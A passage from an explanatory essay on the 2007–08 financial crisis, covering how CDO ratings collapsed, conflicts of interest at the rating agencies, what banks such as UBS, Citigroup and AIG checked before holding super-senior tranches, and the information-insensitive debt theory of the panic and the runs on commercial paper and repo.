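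The simulation also understates the risk of the second layer because Coval and colleagues assume that bonds in different pools default independently, whereas all the pools behind a real CDO depended on American house prices.

### How far the ratings fell

On 10 July 2007, the first day of the mass downgrades, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime MBS tranches and S&P put 612 on watch. Two days later, S&P downgraded 498 of those 612. By the end of the month, it had downgraded more than 1,000 MBS tranches and almost 100 CDO tranches. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007, and 500 of the tranches fell by more than ten grades. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities that had been rated AAA.

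CDOs made from mortgage and other asset-backed securities did especially badly. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of their tranches, and 14% of those it had originally rated AAA. Merrill Lynch arranged 30 AAA tranches of this kind that year, and 27 were later downgraded to "junk" (below investment grade).

AAA tranches of MBS had very different rates of downgrade (a change of opinion) and default (a failure to pay). MacKenzie compares the default rates in S&P's CDO software with what happened to subprime MBS tranches issued from 2005 to 2007.

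| Original rating | Default rate assumed over three years | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

Some of these securities were four years old by then and others only two, so the periods do not match exactly, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The AAA tranches of the MBS mostly kept paying, even though the agencies downgraded a great many of them, so the cushion based on the Depression scenario had been roughly the right size up to that point. More than half of the BBB tranches, from which CDOs were built, had failed. If a CDO department started with a default rate of 0.488%, its estimate was too low by a factor of more than a hundred before it made any assumption about correlation.

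### Who paid for the rating

Before 1929, investors paid the agencies for ratings through subscriptions, but by the time the agencies rated mortgage securities, the sellers paid. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from corporate bonds. Sellers in both markets paid for their own ratings, which raises the question of why this arrangement did more damage in structured finance than in corporate bonds.

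In 2005, a committee of central bankers concluded that the agencies' conflict of interest was unlikely to be materially different for structured securities than for corporate bonds, because an agency that gave bad ratings would lose its reputation. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disagreed in a 2008 report, discussed in SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*. A company cannot easily rebuild itself to get a better rating, but a bank can alter a mortgage deal until the agency's model produces the rating the bank wants. A small number of banks also arranged most of the deals, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a lot of business.

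A bank could shop for ratings by asking several agencies for an opinion and paying only for the favourable ones. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) shows that this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased estimate that contains some error, the seller publishes the best one, and investors take it at face value. The agencies nearly agree about a simple security, so the seller gains little from shopping, but their estimates differ more as complexity increases, which makes the best one more misleading.

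If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better of two estimates is too favourable by 0.56 of a standard deviation on average, and the best of three by 0.85. More competition between agencies therefore makes the bias worse. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but that investors might then buy too few ratings to sustain the market for information.

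Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012) allows the agencies to be dishonest too. An agency in their model can inflate a rating to win the fee, but it risks losing future business if the security fails and investors realise the rating was inflated. In a boom, more investors trust ratings and fewer failures expose the agency, so inflating ratings is more profitable. Two agencies can be worse than one, because the seller can choose whichever offers the better rating.

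### Shopping or catering

Ratings shopping, in which a bank picks the most generous of several honest opinions, should produce a different pattern of failures from dishonest rating. If banks shopped, the worst securities should be those that only one agency rated, since the others would have given a lower grade. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that among CDOs of asset-backed securities, tranches with a single rating, particularly from S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. They call this suggestive evidence. A bank might also have sought only one rating for small or unusual tranches that were riskier for some other reason.

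Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found the opposite in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). Investors paid extra for AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P, but these defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one of them. Each agency also adjusted its ratings upwards when the other's assumptions were more lenient. Bending standards in this way to keep a customer is called catering. The two studies cover different securities and measure different outcomes, so both could be right. But if an agency matches its rival, the bank has little reason to shop, which fits a market in which Moody's and S&P each rated about nine CDOs in ten.

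The best evidence that standards were relaxed comes from Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They compared the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes justified by one leading agency's own model. The agency often approved a larger tranche than its model supported, and these upward adjustments were largest for the CDOs whose AAA tranches were smallest under the model. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected good judgement about facts that the model missed, the opposite should have happened. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's AA default standard. Once Griffin and Tang corrected for both the larger tranches and the looser default standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

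Rating standards for MBS also seem to have slipped, though by less. MacKenzie cites research by Ashcraft and colleagues showing that the share of a subprime or similar deal rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after allowing for the quality of the loans. In a typical deal, that would shrink the tranches below AAA from about 24% of the total to 19%. MacKenzie considers this change modest compared with default rates that were up to 300 times higher than expected.

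The comparison is not quite fair, because a small change in a cushion can greatly change the chance of default. In the earlier example of 100 independent mortgages with a 10% default rate, a senior tranche with a 20% cushion fails about 0.08% of the time. With a 15% cushion it fails 4% of the time, fifty times as often. Correlation between the loans makes this effect much weaker, so it does not show that slipping standards were the main cause. But they could have mattered more than one would expect from a change of five percentage points.

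### Too many deals and too few analysts

The SEC staff's July 2008 *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* found that Fitch, Moody's and S&P all lacked comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. The agencies sometimes departed from the results of their own models, and two of them issued ratings before resolving questions raised during the analysis. Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reported that two agencies had also failed to hire CDO staff as fast as the number of deals grew.

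The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, attributed these failings mainly to workload. But workload is hard to separate from the issuer-pays system, because an overstretched agency that turned deals away or charged more to hire analysts would have risked losing the business to its rivals.

Some analysts knew that the work was poor. In an April 2007 email quoted in the SEC report, one complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In December 2006, a manager at the same agency had written that he hoped they would all be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. Investigators chose these messages from a very large number, so they are poor evidence of what most analysts thought, but they show that people with some authority had doubts before the downgrades began.

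### Honest error and profitable error

S&P said in its defence that it had not foreseen the housing collapse. Its president told Congress in *Testimony of Deven Sharma* that if the firm had anticipated events, it would have used different forecasts and "would not have assigned many of the original ratings". A good deal of evidence supports the claim of honest error. S&P chose 0.3 when CDOs of mortgage securities were a small business, and MacKenzie found no critic at the time who singled out that number as too low.

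He also points out that the agencies did merge the underlying pools and analyse the individual companies when they rated CDO-squareds made from corporate debt, which brought in fees too. One department handled both layers of those deals. If fees alone had decided the method, the agencies should have used the easier one in both cases.

The US government took a harsher view. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that the likely effect on its relations with issuers had at least partly influenced its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model. In 2017, Moody's settled with the department, 21 states and the District of Columbia for almost $864 million. The company acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard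 than its published one without telling the public. Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the agencies had committed fraud.

The bond method and the 0.3 figure probably began as honest errors, but they lasted because of bias. An error that made ratings too strict would have lost an agency business, so somebody would have looked into it quickly. These errors made ratings too lenient, which brought in fees. By 2006 people inside one agency had a result that contradicted the central assumption of its CDO ratings, but nobody had a reason to follow it up.

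The two causes also did different amounts of damage. The adjustments Griffin and Tang described determined how much of a CDO was rated AAA, and a stricter agency would have approved a smaller AAA tranche. For CDOs made of BBB tranches, even a smaller AAA tranche would often have failed, because no cushion could protect the safest slice once losses had wiped out nearly all of the BBB tranches in the pool. Only a different model would have prevented these securities from being rated AAA, and most of them would then never have been sold.

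## Who bought AAA-rated CDOs, and what they checked

Some of the biggest holders of AAA-rated CDO tranches were the banks that made them. These banks employed mortgage analysts and risk managers and could afford any software on the market. Regulators and the FCIC later examined the banks' records, which show what the banks checked before taking on tens of billions of dollars of these securities.

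### UBS and its $50 billion of super-seniors

UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior CDO tranches just before the crisis began. By mid-2008 it had written them down by $21.7 billion, about half of its $42.8 billion in write-downs, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). UBS had arranged many of the CDOs itself and kept the super-senior tranches because they paid too little to attract outside buyers. But it also bought $20.8 billion of super-senior tranches from other firms, according to its shareholder report, quoted in financial blogger Felix Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

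UBS could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating, and it passed the low rate on to all its trading desks. The CDO desk used the money to hold securities that paid slightly more. The margin was so thin that only a huge position could earn much. If UBS made 0.1% a year, as Deutsche Bank did on similar business, a $50 billion position would earn $50 million a year, and the write-downs would equal more than 400 years of earnings.

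The bank measured this risk mainly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a position could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. Super-seniors barely affected VaR, partly because they were rated AAA and partly because UBS counted some of them as fully hedged when it had bought protection against only the first 2–4% of losses. It left those positions out of the reports that senior managers saw. The eventual write-downs came to 43% of the $50 billion.

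UBS approved the deals one at a time and late in the process. For some hedged positions, approval began only after the desk had acquired the tranche. Most business lines had no limit on total holdings, so nobody ever had to decide whether UBS should own $50 billion of super-seniors.

Other parts of UBS had relevant information. Its research group gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but the risk department's systems had too little data on the year in which lenders made the underlying loans. Internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could suddenly exhaust a CDO's junior tranches. The committee asked for an in-depth review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

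The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risks to earn bonuses. UBS was still adding super-seniors in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that its managers trusted them, and even its research analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer. But the bank's pay system gave staff little incentive to question them. According to Swissinfo, UBS criticised itself in its own report for paying bonuses on gross revenue without formally considering whether the earnings were sound or would last. UBS also admitted in the report that its market-risk team had not challenged the CDO desk enough, according to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008).

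### Citigroup's holdings and its promises to buy

In the summer and autumn of 2007, Citigroup told investors that its investment bank had reduced its subprime exposure to about $13 billion. The SEC later alleged that this figure left out about $43 billion more. In a 2010 letter citing Citigroup's risk review, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission divided the missing amount into $16 billion of super-senior tranches that the bank owned and $27 billion that came from promises to buy securities from other investors.

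Most of these promises were "liquidity puts". Citigroup had sold the AAA tranches of some CDOs as commercial paper, which the CDOs had to sell again every few days or weeks as it matured. To reassure investors and rating agencies, Citibank promised to buy the paper if nobody else would. The FCIC found that the committee responsible for new financial products approved the puts after considering the credit risk of the collateral, but not the risk that a general market panic could drive away all the paper's buyers at once. According to a later internal document, Citigroup paid its CDO traders for creating deals, regardless of later losses, so they had a reason to price the puts too cheaply.

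Murray Barnes, the manager responsible for overseeing the market risk of Citigroup's CDO desk, told the FCIC that the bank had a limit on its super-senior tranches (*Testimony of Murray Barnes*, 2010). Until the market seized up in 2007, Citigroup valued these tranches at the recent sale prices of similar AAA tranches, so it generally kept them on its books at what it had paid. This method was close to circular, because the other buyers were relying on the ratings too. Citigroup developed a model based on the cash flows of the underlying mortgage securities only after sales of new CDOs had frozen.

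Senior managers gave these positions little attention. According to HousingWire, Charles Prince, the chief executive, told the FCIC that $40 billion of "AAA rated, zero risk paper" would not "in any way have excited my attention". Maheras (2010), co-head of the investment bank, said in *Testimony of Thomas Maheras* that CDOs brought in less than 2% of its $27 billion of revenue in 2006, their best year. That is less than $540 million, and the undisclosed exposure was about 80 times as large. He also described the super-seniors as "rated above AAA", although AAA was the highest rating.

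Citigroup wrote down more than $130 billion between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, according to the article *Citigroup* (2014). That total covers all of the bank's loans and investments, so CDOs account for only part of it. The US government put $45 billion of new capital into the bank to keep it from failing.

### AIG's guarantees

AIG Financial Products, a unit of the insurer AIG, took on much the same risk by selling credit default swaps. Its sales of protection on assets of all kinds grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). These sales included swaps on $54 billion of super-senior CDO tranches.

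Before selling the swaps, AIG used a model designed by the finance professor Gary Gorton. According to the model, the safest tranches of the CDOs were almost certain never to cause AIG an actual loss. But the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral if the tranches fell in market value or if the agencies downgraded AIG itself. AIG made no provision for falling values, so it could run out of cash before any tranche missed a payment. Specialist bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac did not face this danger, because insurance rules stopped them from paying out before a loss occurred.

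AIG's earlier experience with super-senior risk had been good. It had sold protection on the safest layer of pools of corporate debt, which it also thought almost certain not to lose money. In September 2008 it still had $250 billion of exposure to corporate loans and had suffered no material losses on them, according to the chief operating officer of its AIGFP unit, quoted in the *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP*. The document defends Greenberg, AIG's former chief executive, but the officer was describing the unit after Greenberg had left. AIG seems to have made the same mistake as the rating agencies, which treated mortgage tranches as if they were companies.

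ThinkAdvisor's *What Greenberg Might Have Said* (2008) reports that at the end of June 2008, AIG had guaranteed a net $80.3 billion of CDOs made from mixed or mortgage-related securities, including $57.8 billion that involved subprime loans. It also reports that falling market values had produced a loss of $24.8 billion on the whole portfolio. In May 2009, eight months after the first rescue, the chairman of a U.S. House committee put public assistance to AIG at more than $180 billion.

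### What the rating was worth to a buyer

Regulators require banks to fund part of what they own with shareholders' money, known as capital, which costs more than borrowing. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed capital worth 8% of an ordinary corporate loan but only 1.6% of a security rated AAA. The margin on $100 million of the Kleros CDO tranche described earlier was $400,000 a year. Before costs, that is a return of 25% on the $1.6 million of capital required at the AAA rate, compared with 5% on the $8 million required at the corporate loan rate.

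The capital charge depended on the agency's rating, whatever the bank's own analysts thought. A bank that found that a AAA tranche deserved a BBB rating would still have needed to hold only 1.6% capital against it. Careful analysis could not lower the charge, though it could give the bank a reason not to buy.

Banks needed even less capital for securities on their trading books, where the requirement depended on VaR. Hardie and MacKenzie report that Norah Barger of the Federal Reserve suggested much of the buying of the safest CDO tranches happened only because of these lower requirements. Her view is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits UBS, which kept its super-senior tranches on its trading books and needed little capital for them.

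Banks could also lower their capital requirements by buying a swap from AIG, which let them use AIG's credit rating to back the asset. About $379 billion of AIG's $533 billion of swaps in 2007 served this purpose, mostly for European banks. But the swaps covered many kinds of assets, so they are weak evidence of how many CDO buyers mainly wanted to save capital.

Other investors could not buy without the rating. Commercial paper programmes and money market funds generally held only highly rated debt, and the FCIC notes that a AAA rating made CDOs suitable for many investors. A fund manager restricted to AAA securities could still raise returns by choosing the ones that paid slightly more.

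Relying on a label could also be sensible. Citibank's promise backed the Citigroup CDO paper that money market funds bought, so a fund mainly had to consider whether Citibank would honour that promise. Citigroup eventually had to take all of this paper onto its own balance sheet, and so bore the risk that the funds had not examined.

### A small bank with a large portfolio

A Dublin unit brought down Sachsen LB, a publicly owned regional bank in Germany. Hardie and MacKenzie report that the unit made €44.2 million in 2005 on €8.3 billion of investments, including CDOs. A loss of just over half a percent on those investments would have wiped out the year's profit. Bank of New York Mellon made even less on similar business, earning $3 million on commitments of $3.2 billion.

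The Dublin unit's profit was more than 30 times the $1.5 million price of the Intex licence, so a buyer of this size could have run the software on individual mortgage securities. Paying for the analysts and computers needed to study a large portfolio of CDOs would have been much harder and might have used up much of the profit. The margin was worthwhile only if the bank could rely on a AAA rating instead of doing its own research.

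### Unable, unwilling or uninterested

Some investors could not have checked a CDO properly. Others could have done a useful analysis but did not. Some wanted the rating itself, because it reduced the capital they had to hold or satisfied a mandate. Many buyers fit more than one description. UBS, for instance, had the means to investigate its super-senior tranches but had little incentive under the rules to do so.

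Inability to check explains less of the dollar exposure to CDOs than one might expect, because three of the best-equipped institutions in the market carried a large share of the risk. UBS held $50 billion of super-seniors, Citigroup had $43 billion of undisclosed exposure, and AIG guaranteed $57.8 billion of CDOs with subprime collateral. Together that is about $151 billion, or nearly a quarter of the $641 billion of CDOs that Cordell and colleagues counted, though the dates differ and some tranches may be counted twice. These institutions could not fully simulate every CDO, but they could have asked what would happen to a typical one if house prices fell nationally.

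Citigroup's model, built in late 2007, is the best evidence that the banks could have done more. Citigroup had been arranging CDOs for years by then, so it had plenty of time to build one earlier, even though the model took several months to refine and Barnes said that complex products had developed faster than the tools for evaluating them.

Capital rules cannot be the whole explanation either. AIG did not have to set aside the reserves that regulators required for insurance when it sold its swaps, yet it was as confident in the super-seniors as the banks were. Morgan Stanley's mortgage desk bet $2 billion against low-rated subprime securities and bought $14 billion of AAA super-seniors to cover the cost of the bet, according to *More subprime writedowns at Morgan Stanley*. Its traders doubted the loans but still trusted the super-seniors built on them, and the bank wrote down $9.4 billion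 on mortgages in the fourth quarter of 2007.

Most likely, the large institutions sincerely believed the rating, so they saw no need to check, and the capital rules encouraged them to buy on an enormous scale.

### Firms that pulled back

A few firms did stop, including AIG, which began to reduce its sales of protection on subprime CDOs in the spring of 2006 but kept the swaps it had already sold. The arranging banks responded by keeping more of the super-senior risk themselves. Gorton, who had designed AIG's model, told investigators that this "just seemed kind of odd", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*.

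PIMCO, a large investment firm with one of the biggest CDO management businesses in the country, announced that it would not manage any new deals. "We're not going to hurt accounts or damage our reputation for fees," said Scott Simon, one of its managing directors. He told an industry conference that the agencies' methods were too lenient for new types of loans that had little or no track record. Anyone could have raised this objection without running Intex on any mortgages.

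Armand Pastine of Maxim Group, which also managed CDOs, replied at the same conference that giving up a profitable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, including those on tranches originally rated AAA. The agencies downgraded the other six to junk.

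## Why AAA debt was bought without scrutiny, and why scrutiny began in 2007

It can be sensible to buy very safe debt without studying it. The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton (who designed AIG's model) and Bengt Holmström argue that safe debt trades easily because nobody gains by investigating it, and that a financial crisis begins when bad news makes investigating worthwhile.

Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system*, compares safe debt to a pawnshop loan. A pawnbroker who lends $50 against a watch only needs to be sure that it would sell for more than $50, so she does not need to know whether it would sell for $200 or $300. The owner does not need to agree with her on its value either, because he can buy the watch back.

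### What a buyer gains by looking

Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom (2019), in *The Information View of Financial Crises*, give a formula for what investigating is worth. Suppose a buyer can pay a price *p* for a security that will pay an uncertain amount *s*. A buyer who finds out *s* in advance can refuse the security whenever *s* is below *p*, which avoids a loss of *p* − *s*. The value of the information is the average loss avoided across all possible outcomes:

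value of information = E[max(*p* − *s*, 0)]

Here E is the expected value, and the price is assumed to be no higher than the security's expected payment. The buyer investigates only if the result exceeds the cost of investigating. Debt is information-insensitive when investigating is not worth the cost to anyone and everyone knows this.

If a security normally pays 100 but has a 0.1% chance of paying only 40, its fair price is 99.94. Investigating saves the buyer 59.94 one time in a thousand, so it is worth about 0.06. The table repeats this calculation for other probabilities. Its top row uses the three-year default rate assumed for AAA tranches in S&P's CDO software.

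| Chance of the bad outcome | Fair price | Value of looking | Value for $100 million of face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | 99.995 | 0.005 | $4,800 |
| 0.1% | 99.94 | 0.06 | $60,000 |
| 1% | 99.40 | 0.59 | $594,000 |
| 5% | 97.00 | 2.85 | $2,850,000 |

As the chance of a loss rises from 0.1% to 5%, the debt's price falls by about 3%, but checking the debt becomes nearly fifty times as valuable. At 0.1%, a year of Intex would not be worth $1.5 million to an investor with $100 million. Above about 2.6%, the licence would be worth its price if it were enough to reveal the outcome.

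These figures depend on what the buyer believes. A buyer who trusts a rating that implies a 0.1% risk expects to gain only 0.06 by checking. If the true risk is 5%, checking would save 3.00 on average. A mistaken AAA rating therefore discourages the research that would expose the mistake. The theory can explain why people who believed the ratings did not check them, but not why they believed them.

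Shareholders have much more reason to investigate. Suppose the assets behind the security are equally likely to be worth 150 or 250, apart from the 0.1% chance that they are worth 40. The debt pays 100 in both of the normal cases, so its holder has no reason to care which one occurs. A shareholder with a stake of the same expected value would receive about 75 or 125, and finding out which in advance would be worth about 12.5, some 200 times as much as for the debt. In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2020), Dang and his co-authors prove more generally that, of all securities with the same expected payment and backed by the same assets, debt gives buyers the least reason to investigate.

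### Why buyers withdraw

Once some buyers find it worthwhile to investigate, the others are more likely to end up with bad securities. Suppose sellers offer 100 securities, of which 95 will pay 100 and 5 will pay only 40, at 97 each, the fair price for the whole group. If informed buyers take half of the good ones, an average of 52.5 securities remain, including all 5 bad ones, and they are worth only about 94.3 each. An uninformed buyer who still pays 97 should expect to lose money, so buyers who cannot afford to investigate are better off staying away.

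Charging a higher interest rate instead does not solve the problem, as Dang and colleagues explain using a loan of size *L* with collateral that becomes worthless with probability *q*. The lender breaks even by charging interest of *q*/(1 − *q*). But investigating would still save the lender the whole loan with probability *q*, so it is worth *qL* regardless of the interest rate. If investigating costs *γ*, the largest loan that is not worth investigating is *γ*/*q*.

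With a cost of $100,000 and a 0.1% risk, the limit is $100 million. If the risk rises to 5%, the limit falls to $2 million, while the break-even interest rate rises only to about 5.3%. Lenders can keep the loan information-insensitive by lending less against the same collateral, asking for better collateral or lending for a shorter time.

The effect can be severe when the collateral is itself debt, as it was for much of the borrowing against mortgage securities. In an example from Dang and colleagues, scaled here to $100, a bank can normally borrow the full $100 against debt it owns. If bad news reduces the debt's value to $68, the bank can borrow only about $24 without giving the lender a reason to investigate. If worse news reduces the value to $40, the bank can borrow only $4.

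This collapse happens only if investigating the debt is cheap. In the example, it costs 10 cents for each $100 of debt. If it cost more than $10, the bank could still borrow the full $40 in the worst case. Dang and colleagues therefore write that an infinite cost "would be best". Hardie and MacKenzie saw the high cost of checking a CDO as the problem, but under this theory it should have protected CDOs from a panic.

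Dang and colleagues argue that buyers become wary when they suspect someone has investigated a security, even without proof. Hardly anyone had invested in the means to value subprime securities, but buyers in 2007 could not be sure that sellers knew as little as they did.

### From the ABX index to BNP Paribas

Until 2006, subprime mortgage securities had no central market price. That year dealers introduced the ABX, a family of indices based on credit default swaps on subprime mortgage-backed securities. Separate indices covered different ratings, and a new series followed every six months. Gorton (2009), in *Information, Liquidity, and the (Ongoing) Panic of 2007*, argues that the indices brought together scattered information about the value of these securities. The indices also gave investors a simple way to buy protection against losses on the securities or to bet against them. In his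 work on the panic, Gorton stresses that everyone could see the same price, so the risk became common knowledge.

Lower-rated securities lost value first. By the end of March 2007, the BBB indices for the second series of 2006 stood at 70–80% of face value, according to Long Finance's *Trust & Markets*. The AAA indices stayed close to full value. This order fits the theory, since BBB tranches take losses long before AAA ones, but it also means investors had public evidence of trouble for months before they began to doubt AAA securities.

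In June 2007, investors rushed to withdraw money from two Bear Stearns funds with large holdings of subprime securities, and the funds collapsed that summer. The AAA indices then began to fall, and the rating agencies' mass downgrades followed in July. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value some of their assets, and the AAA indices fell further.

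Holmstrom thinks that investors had started to ask their own questions. He cites Perraudin and Wu, who fitted a pricing model to trades in AA-rated home equity tranches between August 2006 and January 2008. Prices stayed close to the model's until the Bear Stearns funds got into trouble, then scattered widely. Holmstrom suspects that traders had relied on ratings and shared reference prices, and then turned to their own knowledge and judgement. The scatter could also have come from traders who knew very little and were guessing, or from hurried sales in a thin market.

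Dang and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Brancati and Macchiavelli, who studied analysts' forecasts of bank profits from 2004 to 2012. At the start of the crisis, more analysts covered banks, and their forecasts moved closer together. The forecasts also began to affect the price of insuring against a bank's default, which they had not done in good times.

Holmstrom treats growing disagreement about prices as a sign of research, while Dang and colleagues treat growing agreement among forecasters as a sign of it. Both readings may be right, since one concerns tranche prices and the other bank profits, but it is hard to test a theory with this kind of evidence if either pattern can support it. The extra analysts are better evidence because they show that people put more effort into research.

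### The run on commercial paper

Short-term lenders withdrew the most money from asset-backed commercial paper. A lender with doubts could wait a few days or weeks for the paper to mature and then refuse to buy more, without analysing any mortgages.

Dang and colleagues report that the market shrank from $1.2 trillion to about $420 billion. Newly issued paper also tended to have shorter maturities as worries about banks grew. The theory predicts both changes, but they also fit a simpler explanation that Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden gives in his published comments on Holmstrom's paper. Lenders decide whether to renew their whole investment each time short-term debt matures, so they may leave just because they expect others to leave. This can happen even if nobody learns anything about the collateral or suspects that someone else has.

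The timing of the panic is disputed too. Gorton calls it the panic of 2007, but Dwyer and Tkac prefer to describe 2007 and most of 2008 as turmoil, followed by a financial crisis in September and October 2008. Their description is more compatible with the failure of Lehman Brothers being a cause.

### How big was the run on repo?

Investment banks also borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repo. In a repo, a bank sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The lender usually pays less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. A bank with $10 billion of bonds can borrow $9.5 billion with a 5% haircut, but only $5.5 billion if the haircut rises to 45%. It must then find $4 billion elsewhere or sell assets quickly.

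Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that repo haircuts on mortgage and other structured securities rose sharply during the crisis. Dang and colleagues note that haircuts reached 100% for some types of collateral, which meant that nobody would lend against them. Gorton and Metrick concluded that the banking system had suffered a modern form of bank run, with repo lenders in place of depositors.

Haircuts show how the terms of lending changed, but not how much lending there was. In *Sizing Up Repo* (2014), Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov measured how much money market funds and other nonbank lenders lent to dealer banks through repo. Repo backed by private asset-backed securities fell by $182 billion, almost to zero. That looks like a run, but the fall was much smaller than the contraction in asset-backed commercial paper, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues put at $662 billion in slides on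 the same research. Before the crisis, repo from money market funds had financed only about 3% of outstanding private mortgage and asset-backed securities, according to a 2011 draft by Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

The two sets of findings come from different parts of the market. Gorton and Metrick's haircuts are from trades between dealers, and in a 2012 draft Krishnamurthy and colleagues found smaller increases among the lenders they studied. Some of these lenders hardly changed their haircuts and instead stopped lending, as they did with Lehman. Haircuts could therefore have risen steeply between dealers while other lenders withdrew without changing their terms.

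ICMA, a trade association for capital-market firms, also claims that Gorton and Metrick calibrated their model badly. ICMA has a stake in this because their paper helped inspire proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues have the better evidence on the size of repo lending, since they measured it directly. Repo provided too little of the funding for mortgage securities to explain the whole crisis. It still mattered a lot to a few dealer banks, including Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, which had to turn to the Federal Reserve for funding. Repo backed by US Treasury bonds barely suffered, so lenders were avoiding doubtful collateral rather than repo altogether. This supports the theory in one respect.

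### Why CDOs stopped trading

Short-term lenders could get out by letting their loans mature, but the owner of a CDO tranche had to find a buyer, and by then there were few. *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs* (Beltran, Cordell and Thomas, 2016) examines the market's collapse. Many securities stopped trading, and those that did trade, especially CDOs, sold for well below what they seemed to be worth.

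Beltran and colleagues argue that sellers knew more than buyers. The banks had put the CDOs together, and some also owned businesses that made or serviced the underlying mortgages. Suppose half of the tranches are worth 80 and half are worth 20, and only the owners know which are which. A buyer who offers the average of 50 will mostly be sold tranches worth 20, because owners of the better ones will accept that price only if they are desperate for cash. The buyer therefore offers 20, and the better tranches stop trading. Using a model of this kind, they show that unequal information could explain the collapse, but this does not prove that it was the main cause.

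The banks lost heavily on their own CDOs, so they probably did not know much more than buyers before 2007. They probably knew more once they began to examine the underlying mortgages, as Citigroup did from late 2007. An outside buyer would then have been dealing with a better-informed seller, so scrutiny may have made CDOs harder to sell.

### Useful ignorance or stored-up risk

Holmstrom concludes that opacity is often useful. His example is De Beers, which sold diamonds in sealed assortments and did not let buyers pick out the best stones. This saved everybody the work of inspecting the stones and kept expert buyers from leaving the worst ones to the rest. He thinks debt markets work similarly, and that publishing more information can help experts and hurt everybody else. But he accepts that whatever makes debt easy to trade in good times "pushes risk into the tail", meaning it makes rare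 disasters worse.

Some evidence from past crises supports Holmstrom. After the US government temporarily closed the banks in 1933, New York's regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of state banks, while national regulators went on publishing theirs. According to research by Anderson and Copeland, cited by Dang and colleagues, the state banks gained deposits. In 2011, European authorities released detailed information about banks' holdings, and markets did not calm down. Holmstrom concedes that Europe may have lacked the money to recapitalise its banks, so the problem may have been the bad news itself.

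Both examples concern disclosure after a panic had begun, and earlier disclosure could have a different effect. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2012) models an economy in which lenders stop examining collateral during a boom. Borrowers with poor collateral can then get loans, which raises output, but lenders know less and less about the collateral. Eventually even a small shock can make them start checking, and lending and output fall. In this model, private lenders produce too little information, but eliminating all fragility would not always be worth the lost output.

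Scrutiny does not always cause a general panic. Dang and colleagues discuss a study by Pérignon, Thesmar and Vuillemey of European banks' certificates of deposit, a form of short-term borrowing, from 2008 to 2014. Some banks lost this funding, but the market as a whole never froze. The banks that lost it tended to be those whose performance was about to get worse, so lenders seem to have distinguished weak banks from strong ones.

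The argument for not looking is even weaker for investors who planned to keep their AAA securities. Looking is worth more on a larger holding, but much of its cost is fixed. In the example with a 0.1% risk, looking is worth $60,000 on a $100 million holding but about $30 million on a $50 billion holding like UBS's, if all of it would fail together. That would justify paying for a serious study of how a national fall in house prices would affect the tranches. The theory fits a money market fund lending for a week much better than it fits UBS.

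Under the theory, ignorance is also beneficial only when both sides share it. In *Opacity and the Optimality of Debt for Liquidity Provision* (2009), Dang, Gorton and Holmström find that trade and welfare are greatest when neither party has any information about what a security will pay. The mortgage market did not meet this condition, because the banks had Clayton's reports on the loans and investors generally did not.

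Holmstrom objects that more transparency would not have given much warning, since the ABX did not predict the wider crisis. But the index showed only what investors thought of subprime securities, not which banks owned them. An investor who watched the BBB indices fall in March 2007 had no way of knowing about the $43 billion of subprime exposure that Citigroup later left out of its figures. Citigroup could have disclosed that amount without analysing the underlying mortgages.

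## Complexity as a choice of the seller

Sellers decide how complicated to make a security. The layers of a CDO could have been a by-product of something useful, such as finding buyers for unwanted tranches, or a device for confusing investors. Most theories of deliberate complexity are about ordinary consumers, so it is unclear how far they apply to banks and insurers.

### Confused buyers and hidden costs

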